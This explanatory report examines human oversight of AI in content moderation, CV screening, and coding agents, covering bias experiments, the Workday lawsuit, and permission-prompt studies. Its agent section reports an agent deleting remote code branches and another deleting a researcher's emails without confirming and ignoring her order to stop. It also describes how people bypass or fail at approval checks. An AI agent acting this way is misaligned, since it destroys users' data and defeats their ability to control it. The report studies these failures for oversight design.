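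By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The Financial Times had reported that Meta wanted language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. That figure is a share of requests, whereas Hutchinson's title refers to staff. The Financial Times also reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed the cost argument and said its reason was quality.

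Meta cites tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. But Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the models misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. For example, human moderators might make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in others. If AI made 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the totals would be 72 and 15. That is 87 mistakes, 13% fewer overall, even though people who use the less common languages would be worse off. Results for each language would show whether both accounts are true.

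Fewer people remain to correct the mistakes. Some of Meta's teams have lost half or even two-thirds of their staff, according to a Guardian report quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. TikTok is also replacing moderators with AI, and some of those it dismissed are fighting back, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November.

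The work of the remaining moderators changes too, and old targets may no longer suit it. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts and gets 99% of the 800 easy ones and 94% of the 200 hard ones right, for a score of 98%. If AI takes over 600 of the easy posts, she is left with 200 of each kind, and her score falls to 96.5% although she works just as well as before. Hard posts also take longer, so the same daily target leaves her with too little time. If the posts AI takes over are mostly harmless, a larger share of what she sees will be disturbing.

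People will keep a role in appeals in the EU, because Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions by automated means alone. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If overworked reviewers decide appeals badly, future models may learn their mistakes, and the platform may then measure the models' accuracy against the same faulty decisions.

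## What happens when employers review candidates ranked by a vendor's software?

Recruiters who use screening software, like content moderators, mostly judge what the software shows them. If 500 people apply for a job, a recruiter may read the 20 highest-ranked CVs carefully and never open the rest. Some good applicants will be rejected without anyone at the employer considering them.

### From CV to shortlist

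Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide screening into five stages:

1. The software extracts skills, past jobs and qualifications from each CV and from the job description. People write and lay out their CVs in so many ways that this is still difficult.
2. It turns the extracted text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about.
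3. It scores each applicant by comparing the CV's vector with the job's, or by asking a large language model for a recommendation.
4. It ranks the applicants by score and produces a shortlist.
5. A recruiter reviews the shortlist and makes the final decision.

A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The software multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for accounting and one for Spanish, and the job's vector was (4, 3). An applicant with (4, 3) would score 1. An applicant with (0, 5), who speaks excellent Spanish but knows no accounting, would score (0 × 4 + 5 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. Real vectors can have thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a recruiter could name, so she can't easily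 find out why an applicant scored 0.6.

Older software that matches keywords is easier to inspect, but it misses applicants who describe the right skill in other words. Newer products may rely on a language model from a third company. Punzi and colleagues warn that the vendor may then lack technical information about part of its product, which makes the product harder for the employer to oversee.

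A recruiter may see only a label for how well a candidate matches the job. Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting. It shows the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a notice that it couldn't score the applicant, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday designed the labels, and each employer decides whether to switch the feature on.

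### The rejections nobody reviews

Suppose 40 of the 500 applicants are well qualified, and the software's shortlist of 20 includes 15 of them. A recruiter with perfect judgement rejects the five weak candidates on the list and interviews the other 15. The software made 30 mistakes by including five weak candidates and leaving out 25 good ones. The recruiter corrected five of those mistakes, or 17%, and could not have done better with the list she had. Her decisions still look like careful oversight in the log, because she rejected a quarter of the software's suggestions.

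Nobody on the shortlist gets an interview until the recruiter agrees. She can overrule the software on other applicants only if the interface lets her open the lower-ranked CVs, which she can't do if it rejects people automatically or leaves them out of her view. A nurse is better placed to catch mistakes, because a patient missed by sepsis software is still on the ward, where she may notice that he looks ill. The recruiter has no similar chance, because rejected applicants go away.

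The recruiter could look for missed candidates by opening a random sample of the 480 hidden CVs. If she read 48 of them, she would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one of the 25 good applicants. At a minute each, this would take 48 minutes. To do this, she needs the builder to make those CVs accessible and the employer to give her the time.

In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). These answers were self-reported, though, and "human review" could mean anything from reading a CV to approving a list of 480 rejections with one click.

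### How closely people follow a biased ranking

Reviewers may not correct a biased tool even when they can see every candidate. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Most weren't professional recruiters.

Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. They included a fifth man who was clearly unqualified, partly to test whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse, so each choice revealed a preference.

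Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how often three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking CVs. They also reversed this bias for some participants.

| AI's recommendations | Share of recommendations that went to white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates: high-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
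|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

The percentages for participants are estimates from a statistical model. Participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's when its bias was moderate, and they resisted a little when it was severe. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington.

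Even participants who called the AI's advice poor were influenced by it. When the AI was severely biased in favour of non-white candidates, they were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-paid jobs than when they had no AI. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference to the AI's influence.

Following the AI was not necessarily careless, because the four candidates were equally good and a participant could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The discrimination becomes visible only across many such choices, so a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time may never notice it. Because the candidates were equally good, the experiment also can't show how often people would follow the AI if it passed over a clearly better candidate.

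Wilson and colleagues also discarded the 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. This is a sensible way to remove inattentive participants, but tired recruiters may be inattentive too, so the results could understate how much a busy office relies on the software.

### Professionals who were told about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living. About half worked in human resources and half in banking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how they chose between applicants.

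The applicants were 528 real people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The researchers used their results to train two kinds of AI for each sector. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both, which made it less accurate. It got 84.5% of its hiring predictions right, compared with 91.3% for the generic AI. The researchers had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

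Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The screen listed both applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, with a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade from the AI. The human resources professionals earned more if a person they had hired did more sums correctly, and the bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

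The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups still followed their AI's advice equally often, about 55% of the time, and participants' oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

That is a low figure for a choice between two applicants, since someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would agree with it about half the time. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed the AI much more closely. One likely reason is that their candidates were equally qualified, while the European professionals had visible differences to weigh and money at stake. The professionals relied less on the AI, but their decisions were still unfair because they had biases of their own. Before the task, 60% said they preferred German applicants, and people in each country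 tended to favour applicants from their own country. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

### What the vendor can fix and what the employer can

Both experiments varied the AI's advice and kept the screen layout the same. They therefore provide good evidence about biased recommendations, which the vendor controls, but little about whether a different interface would help. For example, neither tested a screen that hides the ranking until the recruiter has made her own choice.

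The vendor can make the recommendations fairer, as the fair AI did for gender. It could also hide nationality and gender from the recruiter, which the researchers didn't try. Warnings look less promising, because people who had read about the generic AI's bias still followed it as often as the fair one.

After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 participants. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, participants put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer can write that guidance and tell recruiters that a fair process is one of the company's interests, but a vendor can only suggest these steps because it has no authority over the recruiters.

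Training may help, although the evidence is weak. Before choosing candidates, some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. The test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and for Asian candidates the change was fewer selections for low-paid jobs. Psychologists also disagree about how well the test predicts discrimination, as Laux and Ruschemeier note.

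Giving reviewers enough time is also the employer's responsibility. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone about a minute per qualified candidate, so they couldn't test whether more time would have helped. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) suggests that it might. The study compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database themselves, AI matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's alone, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company.

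This doesn't necessarily conflict with the two experiments, because a recruiter who searches for herself isn't reacting to somebody else's ranking. People may produce a fair list on their own and still fail to correct an unfair one. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose almost evenly between white and non-white candidates for high-paid jobs until the AI gave biased advice. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the same researchers, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop don't address this problem.

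### Three women, four men

An employer that wants its recruiters to catch unfair shortlists has to tell them what makes a shortlist unfair. This is hard even in the small example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. Three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the vendor's minimum of 80%. The vendor would call that list unfair whoever the applicants were. The employer might disagree after looking at the seven people selected, and the vendor's threshold would not bind a European court.

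Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the threshold doesn't bind the recruiter either, because her task under the AI Act includes protecting applicants' fundamental rights. She may therefore have to choose between the vendor's threshold and her own judgement, and her manager may disagree with her choice.

The ratio means very little with ten women and ten men. Seven interviews can't be divided equally, and the closest split, four to three, gives a ratio of 75%, so any selection of seven people breaks the 80% rule for one group or the other. If the employer chose at random, women would receive three or fewer of the interviews half the time. An eighth interview, given to a woman, would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%.

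The same ratio is more informative when the groups are larger. If 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men get interviews, a random draw would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. If 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men get interviews, it would happen less than once in 100,000 draws. Chance would then be a very poor explanation, though the employer might still have a lawful explanation, such as a difference in qualifications.

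Results for large groups can also pass the test and still deserve attention. If 330 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men get interviews, the ratio is 82.5%, which is above the threshold, but a random draw would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 attempts. A recruiter with one vacancy can't collect enough data to see this. The employer could combine its results over a year, and the vendor could combine results from all its customers with their permission.

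### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates must make sure that an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. A vendor can commission the audit and share it with its customers, but the employer remains legally responsible for complying.

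Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the law's penalties are up to $1,500 per violation per day, and cites a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller found problems with the law's enforcement.

Many employers have too few applicants for a useful calculation, so the city's rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This solves the problem of small numbers but can hide what happens at any one employer, as in this invented example:

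| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| All other employers | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 100% |
| Pooled audit | 380 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 95% |

Employer A can publish the vendor's audit, with a ratio of 95%, while its own ratio is 50%. The employer might have caused the difference itself, for example by writing job requirements that count against women, and the audit would not show this.

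Pooling can also show a disparity that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose one employer selects 10% of the women and 10% of the men who apply, and another selects 50% of each. If 900 women and 100 men apply to the first, and 100 women and 900 men apply to the second, the overall selection rate is 14% for women and 46% for men. Women's rate is only about 30% of men's because most of the women applied to the more selective employer.

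Even an audit of one employer's data can leave out the recruiter's decisions. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 100%. The recruiter then interviews 10 of the recommended women and 20 of the recommended men. Women are half as likely as men to get an interview, although the audit of the tool is correct. Recruiters can also make up for a biased tool. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) presents a mathematical model in which the machine's predictions alone are not enough to judge whether the final decisions are fair. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is a practical example, since bias over nationality remained even when the AI did not use nationality.

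The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. An employer whose recruiters can depart from the ranking may therefore argue that it doesn't need an audit. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that such recruiters may follow the ranking anyway, in which case the employer would have neither an audit nor effective oversight.

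### Mobley v. Workday

A case in California is testing whether a vendor is responsible for discrimination when its customers do the hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's platform. All of them turned him down, often within minutes, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

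Mobley first had to show that US discrimination law covers a company that wasn't going to employ him. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim because he hadn't shown that Workday was an "employment agency", as Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains. But the law also covers any "agent" of an employer, someone who acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. Mobley amended his claim, and in July 2024 Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting candidates or sending them on to an interview.

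Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. She also explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent. Workday's software, however, allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. An employer that sets its own strict filter in a vendor's tool therefore can't expect the vendor to be held responsible for that filter under this theory.

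Control is the weakest part of the agency theory. An employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise each score, so a vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor. Oddly, this argument would protect a vendor more the less it let its customers see. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and override individual decisions. On this view, the recruiter's power to override the software helps make the vendor liable.

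In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that other affected people can join. The decision was preliminary and mainly allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify those people. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received the result, or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. An applicant with a "low" score could therefore be included even if a recruiter made the final decision.

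Workday replied that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. It also warned that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its platform in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join the lawsuit. Lin answered that the figure didn't account for the limits on who could join, and that the size of an alleged wrong was no reason not to tell people about it. In her view, the central question was whether the AI put older applicants at a disadvantage, however much weight each employer gave it. In July 2025 she expanded the case to include features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

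The rulings of 2026 were mostly about evidence. In May the court refused the applicants' request for data on people who had applied to Workday's customers. In July it settled the remaining question by finding that Workday doesn't possess the data, although the data is stored on Workday's servers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the data is in separate, password-protected accounts, which Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. In June a judge allowed claims under Californian law to continue because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

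The court also held that Workday can keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because its lawyers had prepared the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom concludes that employers can't count on the vendor's tests to defend their decisions and will need their own evidence. The vendor holds the tests and hundreds of employers hold the results, so applicants who sue only the vendor may not be able to obtain either.

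On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says a court would have to examine agency job by job, because each customer switches on and configures the features, and recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective.

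The experiments count against part of this reply because they show that a person can make every final decision and still reproduce the software's bias almost exactly. The recruiter's involvement therefore doesn't rule out the vendor's influence. But neither experiment used Workday's product, and Mobley still has to show that Workday's tools disadvantage older people.

Workday's strongest evidence is that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer had switched on a disputed feature. Of the employers they named, 112 had switched it on and nearly 500 had not. The comparison would weaken the applicants' case if it held up, but such reports can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an employer hires 1% of applicants and its software halves an older person's chances. Her risk of rejection rises from 99% to 99.5%, which she could never notice from her own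 applications. Detecting the change would require comparing rejection rates by age across many thousands of people, and Workday says the data in the case doesn't include age.

Employers can argue the opposite, that the software was responsible. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. On 9 March 2027 in California, Lin will hear Workday's request to break up the collective and the applicants' request for a class action.

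## What changes when the system overseen is an AI agent?

Because an AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, its overseer has to judge a long piece of work instead of a single ranking or alert. Suppose a company's developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the billing software. The agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests the result, which may take a minute or several hours. The laboratory that built the agent designed the activity summaries, the stop button and the permission prompts, which ask the developer to approve an action before it happens. Her employer decides how much time she can spend using these tools.

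Using an AI agent can take up much of the working week. According to Anthropic, people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Long tasks instead of single outputs

A person overseeing an agent has to review many actions, and even a careful reviewer will eventually make a mistake. If a developer catches 95% of dangerous commands and her agent proposes 20 of them over a year, there is a 64% chance that she approves at least one, assuming her mistakes are independent. She may also be watching several agents at once. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to, though he goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

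Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. But a disproportionate share of the refusals goes to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about mentoring and would object to this, yet she could have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern.

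Some of an AI agent's actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Nothing in the software enforced her instruction to confirm first.

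### Who can change the settings

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much an agent does alone can be a deliberate design decision by its developer. Claude Code shows how much can depend on the default setting. In March 2026 it asked for approval of every file change and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August the company made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check in this mode allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones. A developer could therefore go from approving each action to stepping in only to stop the agent, without her employer doing anything. Enterprise customers kept the old default at first, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing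 it.

| Setting | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| How the automated check interprets an action and decides whether the user authorised it | Anthropic |
| Default mode for new sessions | Anthropic, unless the customer's administrator or the user has set another |
| Whether auto mode is available at all | The customer's administrator |
| Which systems count as trusted, which actions to block, and which exceptions to allow | The customer, starting from Anthropic's defaults |
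| Mode for a particular session | The employee, among the modes available |

An employer that relies on permission prompts may not know how many its staff see. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Administrators can prevent some of this. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were bypassing checks entirely, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

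The problem extends beyond one product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at 93%. However, they reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do.

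An approval rate, like a hospital's override rate, isn't enough on its own to tell whether people are paying attention. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked only 943 (90%). This assumes people would behave the same way with the check in place. They might review commands more carefully if they saw fewer prompts, or less carefully because they trusted the check.

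Anthropic reported these figures when explaining why it changed its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the code. Each saw only one dangerous command, which Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic also reports that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But it drew those sessions from ones its safety system had already flagged, on accounts whose holders had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

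Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how users' habits change with experience. Its data on approvals covered all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

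Experienced users may be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving each step. This would be sensible if they interrupt at the right moments, but the study doesn't show whether they do. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user, so the figures may partly reflect differences between people rather than the effect of experience. Some of the increase may also come from users finding a setting they had wanted from the start, because the default at the time was to approve everything by hand.

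### What independent studies found

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

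Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). An employer can't learn everything the agent did by reviewing the finished code, because a command that deletes data or a file access that exposes a password may leave no trace there. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

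Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. An employer that emails staff a warning after an incident may therefore achieve little.

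Developers also differed in how much independence they gave their agents. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. If an employer has no policy, each developer may oversee agents differently.

The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative. The researchers received 583 responses and discarded 380, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

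For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent's action depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. For example, if a tired developer clicks "don't ask again", the software can go on approving similar actions after the developer has rested.

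Yan's experiment tested whether rules set in advance work better than prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated review passed on, including all seven excessive ones. The third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

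| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules group blocked the fewest excessive actions, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules instead of deciding in advance. When the assistant then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who reviewed each action by hand approved the same seven actions only 40% of the time. Perhaps those who had set rules felt they had already been careful, though the experiment didn't test this.

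Nobody's money or messages were at stake in the experiment, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the others. The gap between the rules group and the automated review group was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the experiment gives organisations reason to doubt that people will write good rules just because a settings page lets them.

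### Does the law expect people to follow an agent in real time?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do, makes two assumptions that are doubtful for agents. The first is that people can understand the system's behaviour as it happens, but agents may act faster than anyone can read, and several may work together. The second is that people can safely halt or reverse what the system does. However, an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it, and restoring an earlier state is impossible if the agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

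Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people, but it isn't clear that these duties extend to building complex oversight mechanisms. For an agent, such a mechanism might include a separate test environment, a log that someone reads every week and a list of actions that always need a second person.

They go further and conclude that deployers don't have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This is harder to accept, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, which include those measures. The narrower point is stronger, because if a provider instructs deployers only to "monitor the agent's actions", a deployer could plausibly comply by having an employee watch the screen.

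Many agents won't be subject to these duties because they don't count as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider of a general-purpose system can avoid that classification only by consistently excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials suggest otherwise.

### Oversight before and after a run

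Baum and colleagues agree that reacting to individual actions isn't enough, but they think Article 14 can accommodate a different kind of oversight, which they call "anticipatory". The person in charge does much of the work before the agent starts. She writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should respect, and when it must hand control back to a person. After the run she reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the document. The leader of the research group might discover this way that students had been refused, and add a rule that supervision requests take priority.

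The proposal also makes the person in charge responsible for an incomplete document or for records she didn't read, and the provider responsible if its product can't put the document into effect or if the agent departs from it. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing the document could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, and that Article 14 would require providers to make the whole process possible. They argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents if current products can't support this process.

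The usage data support Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about real-time oversight, but for a different reason. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved dangerous commands that were on the screen in plain text. They evidently didn't give the commands enough attention, so making an agent's behaviour easier to understand may not be enough. People can sometimes follow an agent as it works, since the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in 1,000 took more than 45 minutes. The problem of speed and scale is most serious for these long runs, which auto mode makes easier.

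People rejected 39% of plans, which is encouraging for anticipatory oversight because it suggests that they pay more attention before the work starts. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another way to write the code, so the figure doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous one. Other evidence is less favourable. Nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Together with the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment, this suggests that individuals often write poor rules when left to themselves. Few of them seem to inspect the records afterwards; in Wu and colleagues' survey, the figure was 20%.

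None of these studies tested the full proposal. Yan's participants had four broad categories, a single simulated day, and no chance to study the results and improve their rules. An employer could do much better than an individual by having a specialist write the rules and paying someone to read the logs. But Baum and colleagues only cover one person supervising one or more agents, and leave open how oversight would work when several people share the job or an institution is in charge. In the billing example, an administrator would write the rules and a developer would set the task, but the company would still have to decide who reads the log.

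## Which contracts, liability rules and shared procedures make both sides take care?

An organisation may pay for the hours spent reading an agent's log while much of the benefit goes to another organisation, and most improvements to oversight have this problem. A vendor that makes its alerts clearer helps its customers avoid accidents, and a hospital that gives its nurses more time protects the vendor's reputation. How much each side spends therefore depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong.

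Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares how liability rules affect the care people take, including when two parties can each make an accident less likely. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is about people who produce something together and have to share the result.

### When each side waits for the other

Suppose an AI system causes expected harm (the cost of accidents multiplied by their probability) of €120,000 a year. The builder can spend €30,000 on clearer alerts, and the staffing organisation can spend €30,000 on more time for its overseers. Either improvement alone cuts expected harm by €40,000, but together they cut it by €110,000, because clear alerts help most when overseers have time to read them.

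| Who invests | Expected harm | Spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| One side | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 60 | 50 |

If each side bears half the harm, an organisation that invests alone spends 30 to save itself 20, so it doesn't invest. But if the other side has already invested, a second investment cuts the harm by a further 70, and the organisation spends 30 to save itself 35. It is therefore stable for both to invest or for neither to, since neither side can gain by changing its decision alone.

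Now suppose the builder bears only 20% of the harm. The staffing organisation saves 32 by investing alone, so it invests. The builder would then save only 14 by spending 30, so it doesn't invest, and the net gain shrinks from 50 to 10.

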